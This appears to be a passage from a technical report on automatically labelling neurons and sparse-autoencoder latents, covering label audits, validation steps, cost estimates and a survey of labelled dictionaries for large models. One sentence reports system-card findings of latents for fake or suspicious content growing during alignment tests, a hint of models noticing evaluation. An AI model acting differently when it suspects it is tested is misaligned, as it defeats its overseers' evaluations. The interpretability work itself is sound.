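Agreement between explainers is useful evidence because unrelated mistakes seldom match. But language models learn from similar text and can share a bias, as latent 582 suggests. A vague label is also easier to agree on than a precise one. And agreement can't reveal a split like the one between "sta" and "state", since every explainer may describe each latent correctly.

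A label can also influence the people checking it. For latent 10361, the explainers agreed on the label "missing". One expert read the label before the examples, found few matches and rejected it. On a closer look, the expert noticed phrases such as "citation omitted", which express the same idea, and accepted the label. The same expert reversed two other decisions in this way. The two experts who looked at the examples first didn't have this problem, so a reviewing tool should hide the labels until the reviewer has formed a guess.

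### An audit of high-scoring labels

A high score doesn't guarantee a good label either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* audits 300 of OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL, drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 with a simulation score of at least 0.8, which were the highest-scoring 0.6%.

The audit first tested whether each neuron fired on text that fit its label. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each into a test sentence. The audit then searched a large corpus for strings on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether they fit the label. A manual check found more than 95% of the test sentences valid.

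The neurons fired on 64% of the strings that matched their labels, and the labels matched 50% of the strings on which the neurons fired. The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0 for labels paired with random neurons. For example, the neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. It also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

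OpenAI's test allowed such errors because it used only ten excerpts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random, and random text seldom shows that a label is too broad. For example, a neuron might fire only on "2000" but be labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the test has about a 0.5% chance of revealing the error.

One objection is that the audit counts any activation above zero as firing, although OpenAI's labels describe only strong activations. A second version of the audit partly addresses this by fitting a linear rule to each neuron, which amounts to choosing a threshold. F1 rose only to 0.60, so weak activations don't explain most of the errors.

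The audit covers labels from 2023, which GPT-4 wrote for neurons from five top-activating excerpts. Later work changed all of these choices, but newer labels for SAE latents still do poorly on a similar test. In the *SAEExplainer* comparison, texts written from GPT-5's labels activated the latent less than half the time.

The audit also tested whether labels identify neurons that affect the output. One task used prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". The experimenter copied a neuron's activation from a run with a different year and checked whether the answer changed to match. In most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as random ones, though labels about numbers were the main exception. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant tokens had much more effect. No single neuron changed the answer in any task, so part of the failure comes from treating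 neurons as separate units.

### Good scores from random models

A second warning concerns average scores rather than individual labels. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models whose weights were random and had therefore learned nothing from text. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

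- the ordinary trained model;
- the model at the start of training;
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random ones of similar size;
- the same, but with the original token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input) and the matching output weights;
- a control that gives each token a new random vector every time it appears.

Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 latents from each SAE and was also used for fuzzing. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was clearer in the smallest model.

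This seems to conflict with the random baseline from Paulo and colleagues, whose randomly initialised SAE scored 0.55 on fuzzing, compared with 0.76 for a trained one. Both results can hold because Paulo and colleagues put an untrained SAE on a trained model, while Heap and colleagues trained an SAE on a random model. Training allowed that SAE to learn whatever structure the model's activations contained.

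Even a random model has some structure to find, because each token starts with a fixed vector. Suppose the input to a layer is $x = Dz$, where *z* is a sparse list of the properties present in the text and *D* holds a direction for each one. Multiplying by a random weight matrix *W* gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The properties are still present and sparse, but their directions have changed. A real layer also has non-linear steps, but in Heap and colleagues' small simulations the structure remained after those too. The control's score falls to chance because the control breaks the link between a token and its vector.

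Latents from random models are mostly simple. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation is spread over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is token *t*'s share of the latent's total activation in its top examples. A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if latents there represent more abstract properties. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and didn't show this rise.

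Heap and colleagues cite Anthropic's one-layer model as a counterexample, but there too the trained weights scored higher only among latents not tied to a single token. A high average score can therefore come from easy single-token latents, so anyone publishing an average should also report the entropy or the share of single-token latents. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs learn nothing useful from trained models.

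### Cheap checks first

A format check costs almost nothing and would have caught all four of the Neuronpedia cases above. The program should reject an output if it:

- lacks the required marker before the answer;
- is longer than, say, 30 words;
- contains field names from the prompt, such as "TOP_POSITIVE_LOGITS";
- refers to a numbered neuron or to "the given examples".

The third rule would also catch o3's "photo captions" label on Neuronpedia. A match for "related to" should trigger a warning rather than a rejection, because the phrase is sometimes harmless.

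Rejected units can go back to the explainer. If 5% of outputs fail and each attempt is independent, two retries reduce the failures to about 125 per million. But a prompt that produced a rambling output once is likely to do so again, so the retry should allow a longer output or use a different sample of contexts. After two retries, the program should leave the label blank.

Units with too few distinct contexts should not be sent to the explainer. A minimum of 20 would exclude neuron 2771 and the "identifying" latent, if their records are really empty. Units just above the minimum can be labelled, but their labels can't be scored reliably. For a true detection score of 0.74, the standard error is about 0.03 with 200 test contexts and 0.10 with 20. With only 20, a good label could easily score 0.6, so the catalogue should mark it as untested.

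### Scoring and discarding

For everything else, the program can score the label and withhold it if the score falls below a cutoff. A detection score of 0.6 on 200 contexts is nearly three standard errors above chance, so a useless label would rarely pass a cutoff of 0.6. A higher cutoff removes more weak labels but leaves more units unlabeled. A cutoff of 0.63 would discard a quarter of the labels in Paulo and colleagues' main experiment.

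Comparing an explanation's scores can also suggest what is wrong with it. Kim and colleagues note that a low fuzzing score with a high detection score often means that the explainer understood the general context but missed the token-level pattern. In that case, one could list the active tokens separately in a second prompt and ask the explainer about their spelling.

A high score doesn't guarantee that a label is correct, as DECODE's noisy latents and the GPT-2 XL audit show. Testing labels on contexts from the whole activation range, and on near misses, would expose some of the errors that those scores didn't reveal. Scoring also takes far more compute than a format check.

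### Keeping the best of several labels

A low score may only mean that the explainer happened to produce a poor label. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) therefore generated many labels for each neuron of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and kept the one with the highest simulation score. The table shows five candidates for one neuron in the last layer, with some wording shortened.

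| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| Specific delimited terms, particularly technical ones | 0.04 |
| Capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |
| Terms from technical information or official documents | 0.01 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |

The neuron's examples were in English, Russian and Italian, and shared a spelling rather than a subject. Four of the five attempts to explain the neuron missed this pattern. If each attempt had a one-in-five chance of finding it, five attempts would find it at least once 67% of the time, and 25 attempts would do so more than 99% of the time.

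This works only if the candidates differ. Choi and colleagues changed the worked example from one attempt to the next and varied the number of excerpts between 10 and 20. Adding more worked examples, or asking for step-by-step reasoning, lowered the scores. The researchers suggest that both changes made the candidates more alike. However, adding more worked examples also lowered the score of a single attempt.

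The average score rose quickly after the first attempt and then levelled off, following a power law. Choi and colleagues also fine-tuned the explainer, GPT-4o mini, on the best of 50 labels for each of 2,000 neurons. The original model would have needed about 150 attempts to match what the fine-tuned one achieved with 50.

On 100 neurons, the best of 25 labels from the fine-tuned model scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for labels by a human expert. The expert could see the scores and revise, but made only three attempts per neuron on average. The simulator was also trained on machine-written labels, which may have favoured the model's labels. With an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B as the simulator, the averages were 0.38 for the model and 0.34 for the expert.

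Choosing the label with the highest score also favors labels that scored well by luck. If 25 equally good labels had independent errors of 0.03, the top score would be about 0.06 too high. The real effect is usually smaller, because all the candidates are scored on the same test contexts and share much of the error. Choi and colleagues chose labels on one set of excerpts and tested them on another, where scores differed by an average of 0.04.

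Scoring labels on fresh contexts corrects for luck but doesn't fix a weak test. Choi and colleagues selected labels using 20 top excerpts and five random ones per neuron, a mix much like the one that missed errors in the GPT-2 XL audit. Generating more candidate labels doesn't help such a test select a precise label over a slightly broad one.

### Revising against counterexamples

The repair that takes the most compute is to test a label on new text and revise it. Bills and colleagues asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to its own label, ran them through the subject model, and had GPT-4 revise the label based on the activations. OpenAI reported that this increased scores but didn't give the size of the gain in its summary of the work.

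To revise the "sta" latent's label, "words beginning with 'sta'", the explainer might propose testing "stand", "stable" and "state". The latent would not fire on "state", so the label would become "words beginning with 'sta', except 'state'". This corrects the label but not the latent, so a note pointing to the other latent would also help. One expert who used DECODE asked for a simple version of this test, a text box for checking whether a latent fires on typed text.

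The tree-based explainer from Ma and colleagues also revises its explanations, and Paulo and colleagues point to work on vision models in which a language-model agent runs repeated experiments to find a neuron's best explanation. Neither shows how much revision would add after choosing the best of several labels. Until someone tests this, it makes sense to try five new candidates first and save revision for important latents whose explanations still fail.

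### Accepting a dictionary of labels

The checks can be combined into a short procedure:

1. Leave units with fewer than 20 distinct contexts unlabelled.
2. Run the format check on every label, and allow two retries.
3. Score the labels on contexts from documents the explainer hasn't seen, including near misses.
4. Write five new candidates for each label below the cutoff. Choose the best, score it on fresh contexts, and withhold it if it still fails.
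5. Draw a random sample of the accepted labels and have a person compare each with its unit's examples, reading the examples first.
6. Accept the dictionary if the share of bad labels in the sample is below a limit set in advance.

The size of the sample in step 5 depends on the margin of error. For a share of bad labels *p* and a margin *e*, a 95% confidence interval needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

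labels. The worst case is *p* = 0.5, which isn't far from what DECODE's experts found. The table uses that value, and estimates the reading time from the 45 to 65 seconds that those experts took per latent.

| Margin of error | Labels to read | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 percentage points | 97 | 1 to 2 hours |
| ±5 percentage points | 385 | 5 to 7 hours |
| ±3 percentage points | 1,068 | 13 to 19 hours |

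These numbers hardly depend on the size of the dictionary, so 385 labels are enough for 16,000 latents or for ten million. If an early sample suggests that about 10% of labels are bad, 139 are enough for a margin of ±5 points. Estimating each layer separately requires a full sample from each, so a margin of ±10 points for each of the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B would take more than 4,000 labels.

The margin of error covers only sampling error, not mistakes by the reader. DECODE's experts differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a latent well explained or noisy. Having a second person read 50 of the same labels would show how much the result depends on the reader.

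## What labelling a million latents costs

At late-2026 prices, writing labels for a million latents costs from under $100 to more than $60,000, depending mostly on which model writes them. Testing the labels thoroughly with the same model costs many times more than writing them. Running the corpus through the subject model adds a few dollars.

### The formula

Providers charge by the token, and an output token usually costs about five times as much as an input token. The bill for writing labels is

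$$C = N\,a\,b\,\bigl[(c\,S + k\,w\,h)\,p + O\,q\bigr]$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Typical value |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Latents, in millions | 1 |
| *S* | Tokens of instructions and worked examples, the same for every latent | 400 |
| *k* | Contexts per latent | 10 to 40 |
| *w* | Tokens of text per context | 32 |
| *h* | Layout overhead, or prompt tokens per token of text | 1.1 to 4.4 |
| *O* | Output tokens | 30 without reasoning |
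| *p*, *q* | Input and output prices, in dollars per million tokens | – |
| *c* | Price of cached input relative to ordinary input | 0.025 to 0.1, or 1 without caching |
| *b* | Batch multiplier | 0.5, or 1 without batching |
| *a* | Average attempts per latent | 1.05 |

The value of *a* assumes that 5% of outputs fail a format check and go back to the explainer.

According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, caching a shared prefix, such as the instructions, for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price. Each later read costs 10% of the normal price on most models, 5% on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 2.5% on Claude Fable 5.2. When thousands of latents share a cached prefix, the surcharge for caching it is negligible, so the formula leaves it out.

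Providers have often required a prefix of about 1,000 tokens before they cache it, so 400 tokens of instructions may not qualify. Adding worked examples to reach the minimum can then be cheaper. At a tenth of the normal price, 1,000 cached tokens cost as much as 100 uncached ones, a quarter of the price of the uncached instructions.

Labelling a dictionary is rarely urgent, so half-price batch processing should be the default. Anthropic takes 50% off both input and output for batch requests, and this combines with the caching discount. OpenAI's *Flagship models* also lists half-price batch rates, plus discounts of 30% on background requests with a two-hour completion window and 40% on those with an eight-hour window.

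### Checking the formula on EleutherAI's figures

EleutherAI published costs in July 2024 for its average prompt of 963 tokens and a 30-token label. GPT-4o mini cost $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, prices that OpenAI's *Pricing* still listed in September 2026. With no discounts or retries, the cost in dollars per million latents is

$$963 \times 0.15 + 30 \times 0.60 \approx 162$$

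EleutherAI puts the cost at $160. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic priced at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the formula gives about $3,340, and EleutherAI's figure is $3,400. Input tokens make up almost 90% of both bills, so shortening the prompt saves far more than shortening the labels.

EleutherAI also gives totals for 1.5 million latents of GPT-2: $1,300 with Llama 3.1, $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about $200,000 for earlier methods. It doesn't itemise them, but its other figures suggest that the first two cover one call per latent to write the label and one to score it. With Claude, writing the labels would cost $5,100. Adding one detection or fuzzing call per latent, at $2,540 per million calls, would bring that to about $8,900, close to the published $8,500. For all 1.5 million latents, the two calls would use about 2.7 billion tokens, so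 the Llama total implies a price near $0.49 per million tokens, which is plausible for a 70-billion-parameter model at the time.

But one scoring call covers only five contexts. EleutherAI tested each label on 70 contexts per method, which takes 14 calls for detection and 14 for fuzzing. At that rate, detection alone would add more than $50,000 to the Claude bill. The $8,500 therefore probably covers a label and a very rough check for each latent.

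The $200,000 figure is harder to reconstruct. Simulating five contexts per latent with Claude costs $96,000 per million latents, or $144,000 for 1.5 million, and generating the labels would bring the total to about $149,000. A more expensive model or a longer prompt could explain the difference. Either way, nearly all of the money goes on simulation, so the comparison with earlier methods is mainly between ways of testing labels.

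### The $200 estimate

Paulo and colleagues estimate that their setup would cost $200 per million latents. This is difficult to reconcile with the rest of their paper.

Their explainer reads 40 contexts of 32 tokens for each latent, or 1,280 tokens. They don't state a token price, but we can work it out from their table of scoring costs. Fuzzing uses 19,600 input tokens and 249 output tokens per latent, and costs $676 per 100,000 latents with Llama 70B. That is $0.34 per million tokens, and the detection row gives the same price. At that price, the contexts alone would cost about $440 per million latents, more than twice the published figure.

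The full prompt would cost even more. With activation values after each context, a 32-token context takes about 60 tokens. Forty of them, plus 400 tokens of instructions and a 30-token label, come to 2,830 tokens, or about $960 per million latents. Both figures are calculated from the paper's numbers and don't appear in the paper itself.

Several things could explain the gap:

- A shorter prompt. EleutherAI's 2024 prompt had 566 tokens specific to each latent. With a 30-token label and a free cached prefix, that costs $203 at the implied price. But 566 tokens can't hold 40 contexts of 32 tokens.
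- A cheaper model. At GPT-4o mini's prices, 1,280 input tokens and a 30-token label cost $210, if the instructions are left out.
- A batch discount. Half of $440 is $220.

Three assumptions each lead to about $200, so you can't tell from the figure alone which one is right. A budget of $1,000 is safer for the setup described in the paper, at the price implied by its table.

### Testing costs more than writing

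The table compares the cost, in dollars, of writing a million labels with the cost of testing them. The first row uses the estimate above, and the scoring rows scale up the figures Paulo and colleagues give for 100 contexts per latent.

| Step | Tokens per latent | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a label from 40 contexts | 2,830 | 960 | 8,850 |
| Detection | 17,240 | 5,880 | 55,000 |
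| Fuzzing | 19,850 | 6,760 | 62,000 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 36,000 | 315,000 |
| Simulation, token by token | 543,600 | 187,000 | 2,191,000 |

Fuzzing and detection together cost about $12,600 per million latents with Llama, 13 times as much as labelling. If labelling really cost $200 per million, they would cost 63 times as much. The standard test bed uses 200 contexts per latent, twice as many as the table assumes, so testing to that standard would cost about $25,000 per million latents. At that rate, testing the roughly 500 latents that Paulo and colleagues used in their comparisons would cost about $13.

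The two kinds of simulation differ in how the scorer gives its predictions. In the all-at-once version, the scorer reads each context once, and a program calculates the predictions from the probabilities the scorer assigns to possible activation values. This requires the probabilities of tokens in the prompt, which providers of the leading closed models don't offer. In the other version, the scorer writes out a value for every token, which takes 46,700 output tokens per latent.

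Most of the cost of fuzzing and detection comes from repeating the same instructions and worked examples in every call. Each call covers five contexts, so scoring 100 contexts takes 20 calls, each with about 600 to 700 tokens of repeated text. Paulo and colleagues count 14,200 of the 19,600 input tokens for fuzzing as cacheable, and 11,900 of the 17,000 for detection. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the combined cost falls from $12,600 to about $4,600.

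Paulo and colleagues' table also suggests that EleutherAI's scoring cost estimates are too low. EleutherAI lists 53 tokens as specific to each five-context call, but the table implies 255 to 270. Fifty-three is about right for one context, so EleutherAI may have counted one instead of five. Correcting this would raise the estimated cost of a call by about a quarter.

Putting 20 contexts in each call instead of five would also reduce repetition. For fuzzing, it would cut the input from 19,600 tokens to about 9,000. The scorer might make more mistakes with a longer list, so this needs a trial on a few hundred labels first.

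How many labels need testing depends on what the scores are for. A random sample of 1,000 latents is enough to report the average quality of a dictionary, and scoring it costs about $13 with Llama. Withholding individual bad labels requires scoring every label. The cost is proportional to the number of contexts, so using 20 contexts per method instead of 100 would bring it to $2,500 per million latents. Each detection score would then have a standard error of about 0.10.

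An embedding model can do a first pass. It reads about 4,000 tokens per latent for 100 contexts. At Paulo and colleagues' price of $0.13 per million tokens, that comes to about $520 per million latents. They suggest using such methods to separate clearly bad labels from clearly good ones. Across 800 labels, embedding scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with detection scores but only 0.41 with fuzzing scores. The first pass is therefore better at finding labels with the wrong topic than labels that identify the wrong tokens.

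### The cost of collecting activations

The subject model also has to read the corpus. A language model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token it reads. (In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, only those count.) For a 70-billion-parameter model and 10 million tokens, that is

$$2 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{7} = 1.4 \times 10^{18}$$

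operations. Suppose that a data-centre GPU sustains 400 trillion operations per second, about 40% of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100. The pass then takes 3,500 seconds, or about one GPU-hour. The model needs more than one such GPU to fit in memory at 16 bits per parameter, but two GPUs would finish in half the time. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, the whole pass costs about $3.

The SAE encoder adds to this. It multiplies each activation vector by a matrix with one row per latent. For a million latents and vectors of 8,192 numbers, that takes 16 billion operations per token, about 12% of what the 70-billion-parameter model needs. When a small model has many dictionaries, the encoders can take more computation than the model. Encoding all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B with 131,000 latents each takes about 39 billion operations per token, compared with 18 billion for the model itself.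 Even this comes to less than half a GPU-hour for 10 million tokens.

There is therefore little reason to save money on collection. Reading 200 million tokens instead of 10 million with the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 20 GPU-hours, or $60, and would give many rare latents enough contexts to both write a label and test it. Storage is more likely than cost to limit collection.

### Running the explainer locally

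EleutherAI measured 3.14 seconds per label for a compressed Llama 3 70B on one RTX A6000, a workstation GPU. At that rate, writing a million labels one after another would take 36 days. A scoring call covering five contexts took 4.29 seconds. Testing a label on 100 contexts each for fuzzing and detection takes 40 calls, or nearly three minutes. Testing a million labels this way would take the same GPU more than five years.

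Handling one prompt at a time is slow because the model generates one token at a time, and for each token the GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory. If the GPU processes many prompts together, each read of the weights serves all of them. Arithmetic then limits the speed, and most of it is for the prompt tokens rather than the generated ones.

On the data-centre GPU assumed above, a 70-billion-parameter model needs about one second of arithmetic for a 2,830-token label. A million labels would take 275 GPU-hours, or 11 days on one GPU, and cost about $825 in rent. The same work would cost $960 at the implied Llama price, so self-hosting a model of this size saves little over a cheap provider. Self-hosting makes more sense for someone who already has idle GPUs, needs all-at-once simulation, or can't send the text to another company.

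### Three plans at late-2026 prices

The plans below use the providers' list prices from November 2026, the layout with activation values, and 400 tokens of instructions. The two models in each pair have the same prices, so they share a column. The reasoning budget of 1,000 tokens is an assumption. Costs are in dollars per million latents, with no retries.

| | Small model, 10 contexts | Mid-priced model, 40 contexts | Frontier model, 40 contexts, reasoning |
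|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic model | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Input price | 0.10 | 2 | 8 |
| Output price | 0.50 | 10 | 40 |
| Input tokens per latent | 1,000 | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| Output tokens per latent | 30 | 30 | 1,030 |
| Cost at list price | 115 | 5,900 | 63,600 |
| Cost with batch discount | 58 | 2,950 | 31,800 |

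Caching the instructions would cut the cost of the small plan by about a third, the mid-priced plan by 13% and the frontier plan by 5%. The percentage saved is smaller for plans that spend more on contexts and reasoning.

The Claude figures are probably too low. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, Claude 4.7 and later models use a tokenizer that produces about 30% more tokens for the same text. If the table's token estimates match the older tokenizer, the mid-priced plan would cost about $7,700 with Sonnet 5.5 and $5,900 with Sol, even though their prices per token are the same. Sending 100 real prompts to each provider would show the actual token counts on the bill and cost a few dollars at most.

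Reasoning accounts for $40,000 of the frontier plan's $63,600, and every extra hundred reasoning tokens per latent adds $4,000. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 always reasons and that users can't turn this off. The first two plans assume the model answers without reasoning. If a small model writes 300 reasoning tokens before each label, the cost at list price rises from $115 to $265.

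Putting several latents in one prompt would share the cost of the instructions across more labels, but the explainer could mix up the latents' contexts. Haiku 5.5 also charges five times as much per token for prompts over 100,000 tokens. At 2,400 tokens per latent, a prompt reaches that limit with about 41 latents.

Testing labels now costs far more than writing them with a small model. Fuzzing and detection on 100 contexts each take about 36,600 input tokens and 490 output tokens per latent, if the scorer answers without reasoning. With Luna or Haiku, testing a million latents costs about $3,900, or $1,950 with the batch discount, while writing the labels costs $58. Testing would cost $39,000 with Sol or Sonnet at batch prices, and about $156,000 with a frontier model.

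A small scorer can lower the scores, as the comparison of Llama 8B and 70B showed. But EleutherAI found that scores from models of different sizes correlate, and suggested estimating a calibration curve to convert between them. One could score every label with the small model, then score a random 1,000 of them with the mid-priced model for about $39 and use those results to set the cutoff.

When the explainer writes new candidates to replace weak labels, testing them also costs more than writing them. If 30% of labels fail and the explainer writes five new candidates for each, that makes 1.5 million extra labels. In the small plan, they cost about $86 to write and $2,900 to test. Testing each candidate on 20 contexts, then testing only the best one for each latent in full, would reduce the extra testing cost to about $1,200.

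These prices can become outdated within months. In July 2026, Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Luna's prices had fallen by roughly 80%, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output. The small plan would have cost about $1,180 before the cut and $236 after it, and costs $115 with GPT-6 Luna. Prices can also rise. According to TecAdmin, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon costs $2 and $10 until 30 November 2026 and twice as much afterwards, which would raise the mid-priced plan from $5,900 to $11,800.

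### Which savings lose quality

Batch discounts and caching don't affect the labels, but shortening the prompt can make them worse. The Paulo experiments measured how much worse. The table applies those results to the mid-priced plan at list price. Each row shows one change to the full prompt of 40 contexts with activation values.

| Change | Cost per million latents, dollars | Change in fuzzing | Change in detection |
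|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,900 | – | – |
| 16-token contexts | 4,620 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| No activation values | 3,820 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 20 contexts | 3,500 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 10 contexts | 2,300 | −0.03 | −0.03 |

Leaving out the activation values is the best trade-off, since it cuts the cost by 35% and the loss is within the noise. Restoring one number per context would cost about $240. Using 16-token contexts saves less, and cutting the number of contexts saves the most but causes the largest loss.

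These effects come from Llama 3.1 70B, and nobody has published the same comparison for the models in the three plans.

Replacing Llama 70B with Llama 8B had a larger effect than any of these edits. Showing today's small models only ten contexts is therefore a poor way to save money. Having GPT-6 Luna read 40 contexts instead of ten would raise the cost from $115 to $295 per million latents, and the extra $180 is less than a tenth of the cost of testing the labels.

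Reasoning has the weakest evidence behind it. If the model allows reasoning to be turned off, labelling 200 latents with and without it costs less than $20 at list prices and is worth doing before spending $40,000 on reasoning tokens.

For most dictionaries, it makes sense to label every latent with a cheap model first and spend more only on the labels that test badly. At batch prices, a small model can label a million latents from 40 contexts each for about $150, and testing the labels with a small scorer costs $1,950. Having a mid-priced model relabel the worst quarter adds about $740, and retesting those adds $490. The total is about $3,300, roughly a tenth of what the frontier plan costs before any testing.

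## Labelling the dictionaries of large deployed models

The largest complete labelling runs with public results cover open-weight models. Developers of closed models have trained dictionaries with tens of millions of latents but have published labels for only a small selection. The table lists the main cases. Transluce is a non-profit research lab, and Goodfire is an interpretability company.

| Subject model | Units | How many have labels | Explainer and text | Public labels |
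|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2024) | 1, 4 and 34 million latents | 100 random latents, plus those found by searches | Claude 3 Opus and Sonnet, on text without chats | For selected latents |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2024) | 16 million latents | A few examples | People | For those examples |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (Transluce, 2024) | 458,752 neurons | All | Fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, on chats and web pages | Yes |
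| Gemma 2 9B (EleutherAI, 2024–25) | Up to 131,000 latents per layer | About 500 in the main tests | Llama 3.1 70B, on web pages | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct (Goodfire, 2025) | About 65,000 latents in one layer | At least some | Gemini 2.5 Flash, on Neuronpedia | Yes |
| Gemma 3, ten versions (Google DeepMind, 2025) | Over 64 million latents on Neuronpedia | Unfinished in January 2026 | Top-activating texts | Yes |
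| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | 131,000 latents in the middle layer | At least some | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on the Pile | Yes |

### Claude and GPT-4

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes three SAEs for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which was in commercial use at the time. The largest has 34 million latents, but about 65% of them never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did.

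They used automatic labels for two purposes. One was a comparison of 100 random latents with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus explained each unit and then predicted its activations, and it did significantly better on latents. The other was a search for particular concepts:

1. Give Claude a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman".
2. Take the five latents with the highest activation on the last token.
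3. Have Claude 3 Sonnet write an explanation of each.
4. Have a person judge whether the concept is the most important part of any explanation.

The wording of a label could determine whether a latent counted as a match for a concept. "Mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would only just count as a latent for Feynman, but the same label with "such as" instead of "especially" would not. The search found latents for about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could list all of them. A missing latent doesn't mean that Claude lacks the concept, since a combination of broader latents may represent it.

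In 2025 Anthropic trained a dictionary of 30 million latents across all the layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku and used it to draw attribution graphs, the diagrams that Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* labels were designed for. Each graph includes only the latents that matter for one prompt.

Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, also focus on small groups of latents. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 2025, researchers looked for latents whose activity on alignment tests had grown during training, and found several related to fake or suspicious content. For Claude Opus 4.6, in 2026, they reported that latents for panic and anxiety were active in some episodes where the model wavered between two answers. Such findings depend heavily on a few labels. If the "panic" latent also fires on urgent writing in general, its activity in those episodes is much less remarkable, so such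 labels need testing on near misses, such as urgent text that expresses no panic, before anyone draws conclusions from them.

OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 in 2024. It published activating texts for some of the latents and names for a few, but reported that many others had no clear pattern. Replacing GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions reduced GPT-4's performance to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. Even perfect labels for all 16 million latents would therefore leave out much of what GPT-4 computes.

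### Open-weight models

Transluce's work on Llama 3.1 is the best-documented example of labelling every unit. Choi and colleagues collected activations on a public set of a million chatbot conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text. The model's neurons can have positive or negative activations, so they labelled each direction separately, for a total of 917,504 labels. One neuron's strongest positive activations were on mentions of eastern places, such as the eastern Sierra, and its strongest negative activations were on places around Seattle and Portland.

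The explainer wrote 25 candidate descriptions for each label, about 23 million in total. The whole job, including scoring, cost about $21,000. A human expert took 3.6 minutes per neuron, so writing one label for each direction by hand would have taken about 55,000 hours.

People using the labels still had work to do. Choi and colleagues built a tool that finds the neurons behind a given answer, and found that some of the most influential neurons had activations well below the top range used to write the labels. The tool also had to group neurons with related labels, because a plain list was too long to read.

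EleutherAI's main contribution is its pipeline rather than a complete set of labels.

Goodfire trained its dictionary for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B on chat data. Neuronpedia shows recent labels for what appears to be this dictionary, including "many" for a latent that fires in "it had too many problems". In 2025, Goodfire also released two labelled SAEs for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. It trained one on R1's mathematical reasoning and the other on more general reasoning.

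*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of the open releases, with dictionaries trained for Gemma 3 models of 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) presented the release as a way to debug unexpected model behaviour and audit AI agents.

In January, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that over 64 million of these latents could be browsed on Neuronpedia. Labels for some of the models were still missing, and the site's team expected to finish them by 14 February. By May, Neuronpedia was hosting a dictionary for Gemma 4.

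The Neuronpedia page for Gemma 4 31B lists a dictionary that David Chanin released in June 2026. It covers the middle one of the model's 60 layers, and there are smaller dictionaries for two smaller Gemma 4 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labelled one of the 31B latents "highlighted in yellow". Neuronpedia draws the dictionary's example texts from 16,384 excerpts of 128 tokens each. These total 2.1 million tokens, about a fifth of what EleutherAI recommends, so many rare latents will have few examples or none.

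Neuronpedia also hosts dictionaries for Qwen 3.5, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, along with Alibaba's own Qwen Scope. A latent can have a page that shows activations but no explanation, so the number of latents on the site is a poor guide to the number of labels. The site covers 8.6 million MLP neurons in ten models as well, with explanations from community researchers.

### Many dictionaries for one model

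A single model can now have hundreds of dictionaries. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer of every Gemma 3 model. They trained four at each site, combining two dictionary sizes (about 16,000 and 262,000 latents) with two levels of sparsity. Each layer therefore has 12 dictionaries and 1.7 million latents.

The five models have 188 layers in total, so these SAEs contain about 314 million latents. Adding the matching set for the chat versions doubles this to 628 million, nearly ten times as many as Neuronpedia listed in January. Even at $58 per million, writing labels for all of them would cost about $36,000, and testing the labels with a small scorer would cost over $1 million.

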